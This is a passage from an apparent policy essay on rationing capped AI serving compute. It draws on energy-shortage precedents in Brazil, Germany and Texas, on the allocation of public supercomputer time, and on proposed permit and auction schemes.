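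Timing would also matter more with AI quotas. A Brazilian who saved electricity at any hour left water in the reservoir for later, so a monthly quota was enough. Unused chip time can't be saved, and a customer could stay within a monthly quota while adding to the load at the busiest hour. ESMAP considers quotas less effective for shortages at peak hours unless meters record when people use power. AI companies already log the time of each request, so they could easily make a quota run down faster at busy hours, as Anthropic did with its session allowances in March 2026.

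ESMAP also describes a way to set quotas without past records, in which customers choose their own baseline and pay for it in advance. A hospital might commit to 10,000 GPU-hours a month at $3 each. If it used only 9,000 in a month when the market price was $5, it would sell back the other 1,000 and pay $25,000 instead of $30,000. If it needed 11,000, it would pay $5 for each extra hour. The method suits newcomers and growing users, but customers would have to choose before they knew a cap was coming, because once they expected the market price to rise above $3, everyone would sign up for far more than they needed and plan to sell the rest.

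## Protected customers in gas and power emergencies

Under its quotas, Brazil asked most customers to save a share of their previous use. In its plan for a gas shortage in 2022, Germany promised some customers a full supply for as long as possible and left factories to absorb most of the loss. Texas also had a list of critical users when its power grid nearly collapsed in February 2021, but the list left out much of the gas industry that fuels its power stations.

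### Germany's three stages

Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021. It cut flows through the Nord Stream pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. The German economy ministry (BMWK)'s *Emergency Plan for Gas*, based on a 2017 EU regulation, has three stages. In the early warning stage, a ministry crisis team monitors supplies while companies trade gas as usual. In the alert stage, supplies have worsened but the market can still cope. In the emergency stage, the state intervenes, and the network regulator becomes the "federal load distributor" and decides who gets gas.

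Germany's economics ministry declared an early warning on March 30, 2022, when there was still enough gas, and asked everyone from households to industry to use less (BMWK, 2022). It moved to the second stage on June 23 (BMWK, *Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action announces alert level*, 2022). The government never declared the third stage, so the rationing plan remained untested.

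EU law protects every household on a gas distribution network. A member state may add small and medium-sized businesses and essential social services, which include health care, emergency services, education and public administration. Together, these may account for no more than 20% of the country's gas use. The state may also protect a district heating plant that cannot switch fuels, but only to the extent that it heats protected customers. In Germany the protected group included hospitals, schools, bakeries and supermarkets, according to Clean Energy Wire's *No fixed shutdown sequence for gas users in case of supply shortage*.

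The 20% limit would have been useful to the officials who handed out A-1 ratings for steel. A government that wants to protect bakeries has to check that they fit under the limit alongside hospitals and schools. A list of protected AI users could have a similar limit, such as 20 million of the 100 million GPU-hours in the earlier example. But a bakery's gas use changes little from year to year, while a hospital's use of AI might grow tenfold. The limit would have to apply to the hours that protected users actually consume, and those users would need a rule for sharing the hours once they reached the limit.

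### Why the regulator published no shutdown order

Industry used more than a third of Germany's gas, and companies wanted to know which of them would lose it first. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, understood why they wanted an order for planning but refused to draw up a fixed one. It argued in March 2022 that the right choice would depend on too many circumstances for an abstract rule, including the weather, the gas in storage, other European countries' needs and how much customers had already saved. Location mattered too, because shutting a factory helps only if pipelines can carry the gas it would have used to where people need it.

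The agency developed criteria instead. Its president, Klaus Müller, said there were six, including the urgency of the measure, the size of the company, the notice it needed to shut down safely and the economic damage, NEWS.am reported. The others were the cost and time of restarting and the company's importance to public supply. Notice is very important for glassmakers because glass that hardens inside a furnace can ruin it. Swimming pools need much less notice, and Müller named them as a possible early cut. The agency generally planned to use the mildest measure that would work, starting with ordering companies to switch to another fuel where they could.

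To apply these criteria, the agency needed information that it did not have. It had collected basic data on large users' connections and consumption around a crisis exercise in 2018. In 2022 it updated the data and asked what would happen to each company, and to the local network, if the gas stopped at short notice. About 2,500 companies that used more than 10 MWh an hour accounted for most industrial consumption. The agency put the answers on a digital platform, which it planned to have ready by October. It also trained 65 specialists for its gas crisis team, who could work in shifts around the clock.

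With no published order to rely on, companies lobbied for exemptions. According to Yerepouni News' *The Energy Shock*, Müller complained of an overflowing mailbox and cited paper and glass makers as harder cases than they looked. Drug companies need glass vials, and food companies need packaging.

The regulator also prepared a much simpler measure. In slides from April 2023, Vespermann (2023), who worked at the agency, listed "proportional load shedding", in which many users have to cut their consumption by a set percentage. This quota requires far less knowledge of each factory than a priority list does. But a company that had already saved gas would have less left to cut, so the agency decided to take past savings into account, as Clean Energy Wire's *German grid regulator to take into account company saving efforts* reported.

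In *Market Design for a Gas Shortage* (2022), the economist Axel Ockenfels warned that companies had weaker reasons to prepare if they did not know who would get gas or at what price. A factory that expects to lose its gas has good reason to install an oil burner, but if it hopes for an exemption, it may spend the money on lobbying instead. Ockenfels also considered a market in certificates for using gas.

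The regulator had the better argument for gas, because an order that ignored the pipelines could have shut factories without any benefit. That argument is much weaker for AI. A provider can answer a hospital's request from almost any data center that runs the same model, so a government could publish the order in advance. It would still need something like the German survey, because usage logs record how many tokens a hospital used, but not what its staff would do without them or whether a smaller model would be good enough.

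### A subsidy for 80% of usual use

Germany avoided physical rationing, but gas became extremely expensive. In December 2022 parliament passed a price relief scheme for the following year, based on a proposal by an expert commission. A household paid 12 cents per kWh for 80% of its expected yearly use and its normal contract price for the rest. Large industrial users paid 7 cents per kWh, before taxes and levies, for an amount of gas equal to 70% of their 2021 consumption.

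The household subsidy was a fixed amount:

relief = (contract price − 12 cents) × 80% of expected use

Suppose a family was expected to use 20,000 kWh and had a contract at 22 cents per kWh. Its relief was €0.10 × 16,000 = €1,600, however much gas it actually used.

| Gas used in the year | Bill without relief | Bill with relief |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 kWh | €4,400 | €2,800 |
| 16,000 kWh | €3,520 | €1,920 |
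| 14,000 kWh | €3,080 | €1,480 |

Every kWh the family saved still took 22 cents off its bill, even after its use fell below 80%. If the government had held the price of all gas at 12 cents, the family would have saved only 12 cents for each kWh. The scheme therefore helped people with their bills without reducing what they gained by using less gas.

The measured savings were large, but most of the evidence comes from before the subsidy began. Oliver Ruhnau and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Nature Energy* that German gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23% below the level expected for the temperatures. High prices and public appeals had already persuaded people to save. In 2023 consumption was still about 17% below its 2018–2021 average, so the subsidy did not end the savings. Mild weather and lower industrial output also reduced demand, so it is unknown how much the subsidy weakened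 or helped the savings.

The relief had the same weakness as Brazil's quotas, because it gave more to people who had used more. At the same contract price, the owner of a large house expected to use 60,000 kWh received €4,800, and someone in a flat expected to use 8,000 kWh received €640.

A government could subsidize a basic amount of AI service in the same way. Suppose a serving cap pushes the market price of a GPU-hour up from $3 to $5, and the government lets universities pay $3 for 80% of their expected use. A university with an expected use of 1,000 hours would get ($5 − $3) × 800 = $1,600, and would still save $5 for each hour it didn't use. But Germany could import more liquefied gas when its customers were willing to pay for it, while a subsidy can't increase the number of GPU-hours available under a cap. If universities used the money to buy more hours, the price would rise for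 everyone else.

### The power cuts in Texas

Power stations failed across Texas during a severe winter storm in mid-February 2021. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service on the grid run by ERCOT, the main Texas operator, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by FERC, the federal energy regulator. The loss was nearly half of the grid's record winter demand of 69,871 MW.

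ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers off to keep the whole grid from failing. The cuts varied between 10,000 and 20,000 MW on February 15 and 16 and lasted nearly three days, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Together with smaller cuts in neighboring regions, they reached 23,418 MW, the most that American grid operators had ever ordered. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. State officials counted 246 deaths from the storm.

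Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that no district went without power for long. But they spared lines that served hospitals and other critical users, and they could not rotate cuts among the remaining lines because nearly all of those had to be off at once. Some homes had no power for days while others near a hospital never lost it, much as São Paulo's distributor had feared in 2001.

Gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors often run on electricity, and much of Texas's electricity comes from gas. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical users. When utilities cut power to these facilities, less gas reached the power stations, so the grid had less electricity and the utilities had to make further cuts. Suppose a utility disconnects 100 MW of customers, including 1 MW of compressors that feed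 a 200 MW power station. If the station stops for lack of gas, the shortage grows by 100 MW.

FERC could not determine how much gas the state lost this way, because the storm also knocked out power to the same facilities. The missing entries probably worsened the crisis rather than caused it. Frozen equipment accounted for about 44% of unplanned generator failures and fuel problems for about 31%, and the power cuts were only one cause of the fuel problems.

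After a freeze in 2011, federal staff recommended that regulators decide whether to exempt critical gas facilities from rolling blackouts, according to TCAP's *Feds*, a summary by a group that buys power for Texas cities. During the 2021 storm, the utility Oncor had to hurriedly add scores of gas facilities to its list of protected customers. Texas passed a law later that year to identify such facilities in advance.

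### Inputs that a priority list can miss

A priority list has to include what its protected users depend on. A hospital may be at the top of the priority list for AI and still lose its scan readings, because the requests come from a radiology software company's account. The hospital may also depend on a records system, a security firm and a login service that use AI. Hospital staff may not know which of these companies rely on a model, just as Texas utilities often did not know which meters belonged to gas compressors.

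But protecting every supplier in full would soon fill the list, because almost any business can find a hospital among its customers. It would also protect work unrelated to hospitals, such as software the radiology company may sell to cosmetic clinics. The EU's rule on district heating is a good model because it protects a plant only to the extent that the plant heats protected customers. An AI provider could do the same by letting a hospital's suppliers attach the hospital's code to requests they make on its behalf, and counting those requests against the hospital's allowance. America's wartime metal allotments passed down the supply chain in this way. A supplier that used the code for other customers would be diverting capacity, which auditors could check for by comparing its requests with the hospital's records.

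### Letting customers choose their priority

The lists in Germany and Texas relied on officials to judge whose supply mattered most. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, proposed letting customers rank themselves. The supplier offers several classes of service and charges more for those it will serve earlier in a shortage. Each class costs what its customers would pay on average for comparable service in a spot market, where the price moves with supply.

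Suppose that many customers each want one GPU-hour a day, and that the value they place on it is spread evenly between $0 and $10. Supply is equally likely to be enough for any share of them, from none to all. If the supplier picks customers at random, each has a 50% chance of service, and the average benefit per customer is 0.5 × $5 = $2.50. If the supplier could always serve those who value the hour most, the average would be $3.33.

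Now suppose the supplier offers two classes, and the half of customers who value the hour at more than $5 choose the upper one. Over good and bad days, the upper class gets service 75% of the time and the lower class 25%. The upper class costs an extra (0.75 − 0.25) × $5 = $2.50 a day, which is exactly what the better service is worth to someone who values the hour at $5. The average benefit, before anyone pays, is:

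½ × (0.75 × $7.50) + ½ × (0.25 × $2.50) = $3.13

Two classes therefore achieve 75% of the possible gain over random service. In this example, *n* classes of equal size achieve 1 − 1/*n*² of that gain, which is 89% with three classes, 94% with four and 96% with five. A few classes are enough because they prevent the worst mistakes, such as serving someone who values the hour at $1 ahead of someone who values it at $9. Further classes only separate customers whose values are close together.

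Chao and Wilson also found that everyone can do at least as well as under random rationing if the supplier returns the extra revenue in equal shares. In the example, each customer would get back $1.25 a day. A customer who values the hour at $2 would then get a benefit of 0.25 × $2 + $1.25 = $1.75, compared with $1 under random rationing. Without the refund, the benefit would be 50 cents. AI companies also sell tiers of service but keep the revenue.

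The supplier can also run the scheme as insurance. Customers pay a premium for the amount of compensation they want if they lose service, and the supplier cuts off those with the least cover first. Whichever form the supplier uses, customers' choices also show how much they would gain from more capacity. Under a serving cap, the government could use those choices to estimate what a higher cap would be worth.

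Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, added that priority service can achieve most of the efficiency of a spot market, which is expensive to run in some industries. Priority service suits industries with costly equipment and output that can't be stored, such as AI serving. According to *Optimal Contract Period for Priority Service*, the right contract length depends on how quickly customers' needs change and how much it costs to make a new contract. Software can attach a priority class to each AI request at almost no cost, so a hospital could choose a high class for an emergency scan and a low one for billing letters a minute later.

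The main objection is that the theory measures value by what people will pay. A poor clinic might choose the lowest class for a diagnosis that a public list would rank near the top. Chao and Wilson's claim that nobody loses also holds only in comparison with random rationing, so a patient whom a public list would have protected could be much worse off.

### Cutting data centers first

American grid operators are now applying both approaches to data centers. Utility Dive reported that Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, makes data centers and other large, non-critical users accept cuts during an emergency. *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to be able to reduce the load of large users that connected after 2025 when the utilities are cutting customers off. It exempts critical industrial users and designated gas facilities, which avoids the mistake of 2021. ERCOT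 must also set up a voluntary service that pays users of at least 75 MW to reduce demand at 24 hours' notice.

In July 2026 the state's utility commission decided the first case under the law's rules for data centers built beside existing power plants. It approved a 260 MW AI data center, developed in partnership with Google, next to a wind farm. In an emergency the center must disconnect completely within 30 minutes, without compensation, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The developers objected that such a fast shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that they had accepted this risk in exchange for a quicker connection.

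Texas also has trouble telling real demand from speculative claims. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that requests to connect to the state's grid had reached 474 GW by August 2026. That was more than five times the grid's peak demand of August 2023, and Abbott paused new data center connections for an audit. To discourage exaggeration, Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose duplicate requests, show that they control the site and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. AI quotas based on declared need would encourage the same exaggeration, but a fee large enough to deter a cloud company would be more than a school could afford.

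Federal regulators have been less willing to let a grid operator put data centers last. PJM, which serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., wanted to connect large users without adding generating capacity to match, if those users agreed to power cuts ahead of an emergency. In October 2026 FERC approved a register of users above 50 MW but rejected this plan, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. It found that the plan interfered with the states' authority over retail customers and appeared to discriminate against large users. But FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and asked the states to write the rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. In November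 Oregon wrote rules that let the utility Pacific Power cut power to data centers first in a crisis, Kiến Thức's *Oregon buộc trung tâm dữ liệu AI tự trả 100% tiền điện* reported.

Newer proposals look much more like priority service, because the data center chooses its class. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes plans from six grid operators. PJM would connect some users sooner if they could reduce their demand within five minutes of an order. A user that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers parts of the central United States, would offer a class whose power use drops to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per MWh. Customers in these classes accept less reliable power in exchange for an earlier connection.

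Emergency powers over data centers have had little use so far. In January 2026 the federal government authorized PJM to order data centers onto their backup generators as a last resort, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Neither PJM nor ERCOT asked them to do so during the January storm, Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reported. Another order covered October 13 to 16, when PJM expected to come within 900 MW of its minimum reserve. It exempted the backup generators of hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and gas pipelines, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). A data center that has to disconnect from the grid can keep answering requests only if it has enough backup power.

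If hospitals come to rely on AI, a grid rule that cuts data centers first could repeat the Texan mistake. A hospital would keep its power but lose the model that reads its scans. Rosner's exception for critical functions is hard to apply to a whole data center, because the same chips may serve a hospital and an advertising agency in the same second. The AI provider could more easily separate their requests by moving the hospital's to another site and refusing less important work there. Under a serving cap, the other site would probably be full already, so the provider would need to know in advance whose requests to refuse.

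## Peer review and emergency access on public research computers

Scientists have always wanted to run more on public research computers than the machines can handle. The agencies that own them mostly ration the time instead of selling it. They ask experts to rank the applications, then give each successful applicant a fixed amount, so the method combines a priority list with a quota.

INCITE, a US Department of Energy program that works this way, allocates up to 60% of the time on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and on Aurora and the smaller Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory. Another program, ALCC, allocates 30% to work that fits the department's mission, and the directors of the two computing centers allocate the last 10% (INCITE 2024). All three count time in node-hours. A node is a server with several GPUs, so one node-hour equals several GPU-hours.

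### One application for a supercomputer

A university team that wants a million node-hours on Aurora to model new alloys can apply to INCITE only between April and June, for time that starts the following January. The team may come from any country and have any source of funding. It pays nothing if it publishes its results, but must pay the full cost if it wants to keep them private. In its latest call, INCITE expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. It suggests that teams asking for less than a fifth of the average award try the other two programs, unless they can show that they need such a large machine.

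A panel of specialists in the team's field judges the science first. One lead reviewer and two others read each proposal, and the panel then meets to rate and rank all the proposals. It considers the likely impact, the method, the team's qualifications and whether the requested computing time is reasonable. The reviewers are anonymous, but they know who the applicants are because applicants must submit their CVs.

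Computing experts from both laboratories then check whether the team's software can use such a large machine efficiently, mainly by looking at earlier test runs. A proposal with weak science cannot win an award, even if its technical report is good. If the science is strong but the software isn't ready, the team may get a small amount of practice time from the directors' 10% and apply again later.

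A committee of laboratory managers makes the final choice, starting from the panels' rankings. It can trim requests to fit in more projects, so the team might get 700,000 node-hours instead of a million. Unsuccessful applicants see the written reviews but not the scores, and an appeal needs evidence of a procedural or clerical error. Even a successful appeal only puts the team in line for whatever time becomes available, because INCITE allocates all its hours at once.

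Winners can also lose time they do not use. ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, which covers the Argonne machines, limits how much managers may take back on two dates each year. Suppose the team won its million node-hours but had used only 80,000 by May 1. Because that is less than 10%, managers could take up to 30% of the unused 920,000, or 276,000. If the team had used 200,000 in total by September 1, still less than a third of its award, they could take up to half of the remaining 524,000. If managers took the maximum both times, the team would lose 538,000 node-hours, more than half of what it won. Managers discuss each case with the team first, and a laboratory that knows a project is waiting for data can let it keep its hours.

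Such rules matter because researchers are poor at predicting when they will need a machine. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that in April 2024 only 27% of projects on Perlmutter, another Energy Department supercomputer, were on pace to use at least 90% of their award by the end of the year, while another 7% had already used that much. By October, 24% had reached that level. Some teams were running out while others held hours they would never use. AI quotas would probably show the same pattern, and pullback could address it without letting people sell their surplus. However, it gives teams that are behind schedule a reason to run pointless jobs in April.

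### Who applies and who wins

INCITE (2025) reported that 75 of 143 proposals for 2026 won awards, and that the proposals requested more than 141 million node-hours in total. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reported the same number of awards for 2024, from 108 proposals that requested 103.5 million node-hours. The success rate fell from 69% to 52% in two years. Both rates seem to include renewals of earlier awards, so they probably overstate the chances of a new proposal. Historically, only a quarter to a third of new proposals have succeeded.

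The hours available to INCITE can be estimated from its sister program, ALCC. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists 36.75 million node-hours on the same three machines. If that is ALCC's 30% share, INCITE's 60% would be about 73.5 million, or roughly half of what its applicants requested.

The awards cover a wide range of fields but a narrower range of institutions. Of the first eleven projects in INCITE (2026), which lists them alphabetically, three are in chemistry, three in physics, two in materials science, two in engineering and one in biology. Researchers at the department's own national laboratories lead six of them. The largest award, for particle physics, gave a team led from Fermilab 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier. A Georgia State University biologist studying DNA repair got 400,000 on Frontier. Eleven projects are a small sample,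 but the laboratories' large share isn't surprising, since their staff work with these machines all the time.

### Public grants of AI tokens

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is closer to what a serving cap would require, because it gives out AI services as well as machine time. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, pooling government computers with capacity donated by companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how applicants can request GPU-hours, tokens or credits, and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers of model services.

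Applicants must work through an eligible organization in the United States, and their project or course must involve AI. They send a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee that includes a representative of every supplier then matches the chosen projects to machines or services, and may change the amount of computing each receives.

Relying on donations makes the supply uncertain. In January 2026 the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were "on pause" as NAIRR resources. A serving cap would make the supply less certain, because companies would give up more income for each hour they donated. A government that wanted a public pool under a cap would probably have to buy the capacity or reserve it by law.

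The NAIRR pilot's first open call drew more than 150 requests, according to Antypas (2024) in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*. Reviewers approved 50 projects, but the pilot had resources for only 35, FedScoop reported in *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, and NSF was setting up a center to run NAIRR permanently. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the new center, which will get $35 million over five years, according to SDSC (2026).

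NAIRR is still a small program, and careful review cannot make up for its shortage of computing power. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculated that its capacity equaled about 5,000 H100 chips, which they thought too little for American researchers, let alone other public users. In May 2026, Anthropic took over more than 40 times as many chips at a single data center.

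### A share for small firms in Europe

The European Union's AI Factories set computing time aside for companies and review small requests much more lightly than large ones. EuroHPC, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, gives up to 30% of its share of computing time to industrial innovation (EuroHPC JU, 2025). This limit also keeps companies from crowding out scientists. Small AI firms pay nothing, while other companies can buy time.

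A firm new to these machines can ask for "Playground" access, which comes with limited resources and takes two working days to get. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* describes a "Fast Lane" that offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days, and a large-scale call with fixed deadlines for anyone who needs more. Fast Lane awards last at most three months and go to applicants in the order they apply, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The full 50,000 hours would keep about 23 GPUs running day and night for three months.

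The EU can approve these requests quickly because it has already made the hard decisions about how much computing time to give industry and which firms get it free. Officials need to check only that a firm is eligible and its request is small enough. A firm with a trivial project can therefore get in ahead of one with an excellent project that applied a day later, but the size limit means such a mistake wastes little time. In the large-scale call, where a mistake would waste more, the EU reviews proposals with one exception. It gives priority to winners of certain awards from its innovation fund without evaluating them again.

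### Supercomputers against COVID-19

In March 2020 the US government and IBM created a route for a single urgent purpose. The White House science office, the Energy Department, NSF and IBM took less than a week to form the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, in which owners of large computers offered free time to researchers working on the disease. Members signed no contracts with one another and agreed only to a short statement of intent. The consortium started with more than 300 petaflops of computing power. Within months it had 43 members and over 600 petaflops, including more than 50,000 GPUs. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.)

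The fullest account is *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), written by people involved in the effort. Researchers applied through an NSF website that already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. A group of experts judged the science, and a group of the computers' owners found a suitable machine. NERSC set aside up to 1.25 million node-hours on its Cori supercomputer and estimated the time for review and matching at one to two days. Getting an account usually took another day or two.

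The first proposal arrived on March 24 and the first project started two days later. Researchers had submitted 100 proposals by May 9, and 50 projects were active by May 15, according to a Department of Energy timeline. By July 1 the consortium had approved 78 proposals and had 68 projects running, ExecutiveBiz reported.

The consortium's results were less impressive than its speed. It supported over 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. Its organizers say the work added a good deal to understanding of the virus and possible treatments, but they call its direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care had the best chance of helping quickly but were among the less successful. Medical teams often had little experience with supercomputers, could not easily get or share patient data, and had weak links to the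 hospitals treating patients. The consortium had been running for more than seven months when it began to favor work on patients' outcomes in November 2020, as Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes* (2020) reported.

Working without contracts also limited the consortium to supporting work that researchers would publish, which ruled out much of the private research on drugs. The consortium had no common system for tracking use, so it lacked good data on how much of the promised capacity the projects used, let alone whose work they displaced. The organizers proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, with agreements negotiated before the next emergency. They compared it to the merchant ships that a country can call on in wartime.

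Emergency access to AI services could fail in the same way. A government could move a million GPU-hours to hospitals in a day, but if doctors could not lawfully put patient records into the model, most of those hours would do little good.

### Delays, established applicants and small requests

The main complaint about peer review is that it is too slow. INCITE's reviews last about four months, and a team that applied at the June 2026 deadline could not start until January 2027, more than six months later. If the team's needs grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates token volume does, they would more than triple in that time. The EU's largest scientific projects take six months to review, although its AI projects for science get an answer in one month, according to Cordova Morey.

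Program managers have responded mostly by adding quicker routes for smaller requests. INCITE applicants can ask the laboratory directors for time year-round. NAIRR now offers start-up awards for projects of up to three months and decides on them within two weeks. But reviews may slow as applications grow. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* says that under the 2024 call, requests received by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month. By January 2026, applicants for NAIRR's ordinary research awards could wait up to three months. The COVID consortium was helped by the urgency of a national emergency and by receiving only about 100 proposals in its first seven weeks.

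Review also tends to favor people who already have access. Applicants look better prepared if they have test results from a large machine, which are harder to get without access to one. At least half of INCITE's panelists are senior figures such as department heads and laboratory fellows, who may feel more confident about teams they know. At NAIRR, 69% of requests came from the most research-intensive universities, 22% from other academic institutions and 5% from nonprofits, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. These figures count requests, not awards, and universities that do the most research would naturally apply most. However, colleges with no one to write a proposal cannot apply.

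Since 2022, INCITE has reserved 10% of its time for researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have not led an INCITE project before. They received 14 of the 75 awards for 2026. INCITE also encourages newcomers to run their tests on the directors' time. ALCC limits each request so that a few large teams cannot take everything. On Frontier, the limit is 2 million of 20 million node-hours. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center assigned an expert helper to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on one of its machines. This help may do more for an inexperienced team than extra hours would, given what happened to the medical projects in 2020.

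The third criticism is the most serious for AI serving. Peer review suits a few hundred projects a year, but a hospital may send a model thousands of requests a day. With 10,000 requests in a day, two reviewers who each spent half an hour on every request would need 10,000 hours in total, a problem that faster review would not fix.

Public programs avoid the problem by reviewing a group's request once and letting the group divide what it gets. In an example from Dahan and colleagues, an instructor applies for 150 students who each need a GPU for 10 hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours. The students don't have to justify each use. The National Research Platform (2026), a shared network of university computers, also offers classrooms a language-model service. A panel could similarly grant a hospital or a school district a yearly block of tokens and take back any unused tokens.

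But reviewers would find those blocks harder to compare than research projects. Each INCITE panel covers one discipline, so materials scientists compare alloy projects with each other, and the laboratory managers decide how much time each field gets. Nobody has comparable expertise in ranking a hospital's scan readings against a school district's tutoring, so dividing compute between them would be a political choice even if experts allocated each sector's share.

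## Permits and auctions proposed for AI compute

Supporters of pricing argue that with prices, nobody has to rank hospitals against schools, because each user decides whether a service is worth the price. Several 2026 proposals would apply this idea to AI compute through permits, auctions or changing prices. The evidence for these proposals comes from equations, simulations and tests on a single chip, so the closest real-world experience is with carbon markets.

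### The case for letting price decide

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, presents the advocates' case for tradable permits for training compute. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits to use it. A developer with little to gain from a run could sell its permits to one with more to gain, so compute would go to "the highest-value uses" without an official having to rank them.

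The argument applies fairly well to serving. Suppose a bank would pay up to $3.50 per GPU-hour to summarize old contracts, and a drug company would pay up to $7 to screen molecules. At $5, the bank would stop and the drug company would continue. An official drawing up a priority list would need to know both figures, and neither company would have much reason to report its own honestly. A price also gives users a reason to switch to smaller models. Christoph admits that carbon markets took years to get right, but concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all."

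Under Christoph's plan, a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. A serving scheme could favor hospitals in the same way, by requiring only half a permit from them per GPU-hour. But then the total compute used would depend on who bought the permits, because 100 million permits would cover 100 million GPU-hours of advertising or 200 million GPU-hours of hospital work. Under a hard cap, a government would do better to subsidize hospitals' permits.

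### A cap-and-trade scheme for AI companies

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, which Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi published in January 2026, applies permits directly to serving. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete with the largest ones. A governing body would limit the power that companies may use each year to run models for consumers. It would not limit training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all development would harm research. Companies above a set level of computing would need allowances, each for a unit of power such as one megawatt. They could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for using more power than their allowances cover.

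The governing body would give allowances away by a formula from carbon markets:

allowances = company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of computing operations the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules.

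Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing. One uses 0.8 units of power per unit of computing and the other uses 1.2. The governing body sets the benchmark at 90% of their average, or 0.9, so each company gets 90 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80 and can sell 10. The other needs 120, so even after buying those 10 it is 20 short and must cut its computing by a sixth or improve its equipment.

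Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computing a company would choose to do. In the model, *x* units of computing leave the company with errors of 1/*x*^*k*, and each unit costs *a*. The company does best with:

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

If permits trade at a price *b*, each unit effectively costs *a* + *b*, because the company must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. Its best choice becomes:

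*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* and *b* both 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to 7.1. The company's free allowance does not appear in either formula, so it affects how much money the company has but not how much computing it does. In this example, a company would be better off than with no scheme if its free allowance covered more than about 8.3 units.

The proof that computing falls depends on assuming a permit price. If every company were like this one and had allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none to buy. The price would drop to zero and computing would return to 10. A tax of 0.01 per unit would cut computing by as much as the permit price. The model does not include users, so it cannot show who would lose service.

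A more serious problem for a serving cap is that the formula does not fix the total number of allowances, because companies earn more by doing more computing. If the formula produced 180 allowances under a cap of 150, the governing body would have to cut every company's allowances by a sixth. Each company would then have a reason to run extra work to claim a larger share next time, as AI companies would under quotas based on past use, like Brazil's. Saved allowances could also push use above the cap in a later year.

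The benchmark also rewards only one kind of efficiency, using less power per operation. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of their cost, partly by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. That method reduces the number of operations per answer, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A company that followed DeepSeek's example would have allowances to spare this year but would receive fewer in later years because it had performed fewer operations.

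Bornstein and Bedi expect efficient start-ups to gain most, because they could earn part of their income by selling allowances, but this seems doubtful. The largest companies would receive the most allowances and can afford the newest chips, and Bornstein and Bedi themselves credit Google with cutting emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Start-ups and universities too small to need allowances would get none to sell.

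Giving allowances away is meant to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries without a cap. This is a reasonable argument for a national scheme, but under a worldwide cap companies would have no uncapped country to move to. Bornstein and Bedi also discuss the objections that regulation slows growth and that a country's security may depend on unrestricted AI. Both objections apply to any cap, however a government divides it.

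### An auction for earlier service

Annual permits do not determine whose request a busy chip should process next. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose letting users bid for earlier service. They argue that the two or three fixed-price tiers most providers sell are too coarse to reflect how much different users mind waiting.

The auction groups requests that begin with the same text, such as a long report, so that a server can process the report once and keep the results in memory for the next request. If the server took requests strictly in order of bid, it might have to discard those results to serve an unrelated request, then process the report again. Bids decide only the order of the groups and the order within each group, and the group with the highest average bid goes first.

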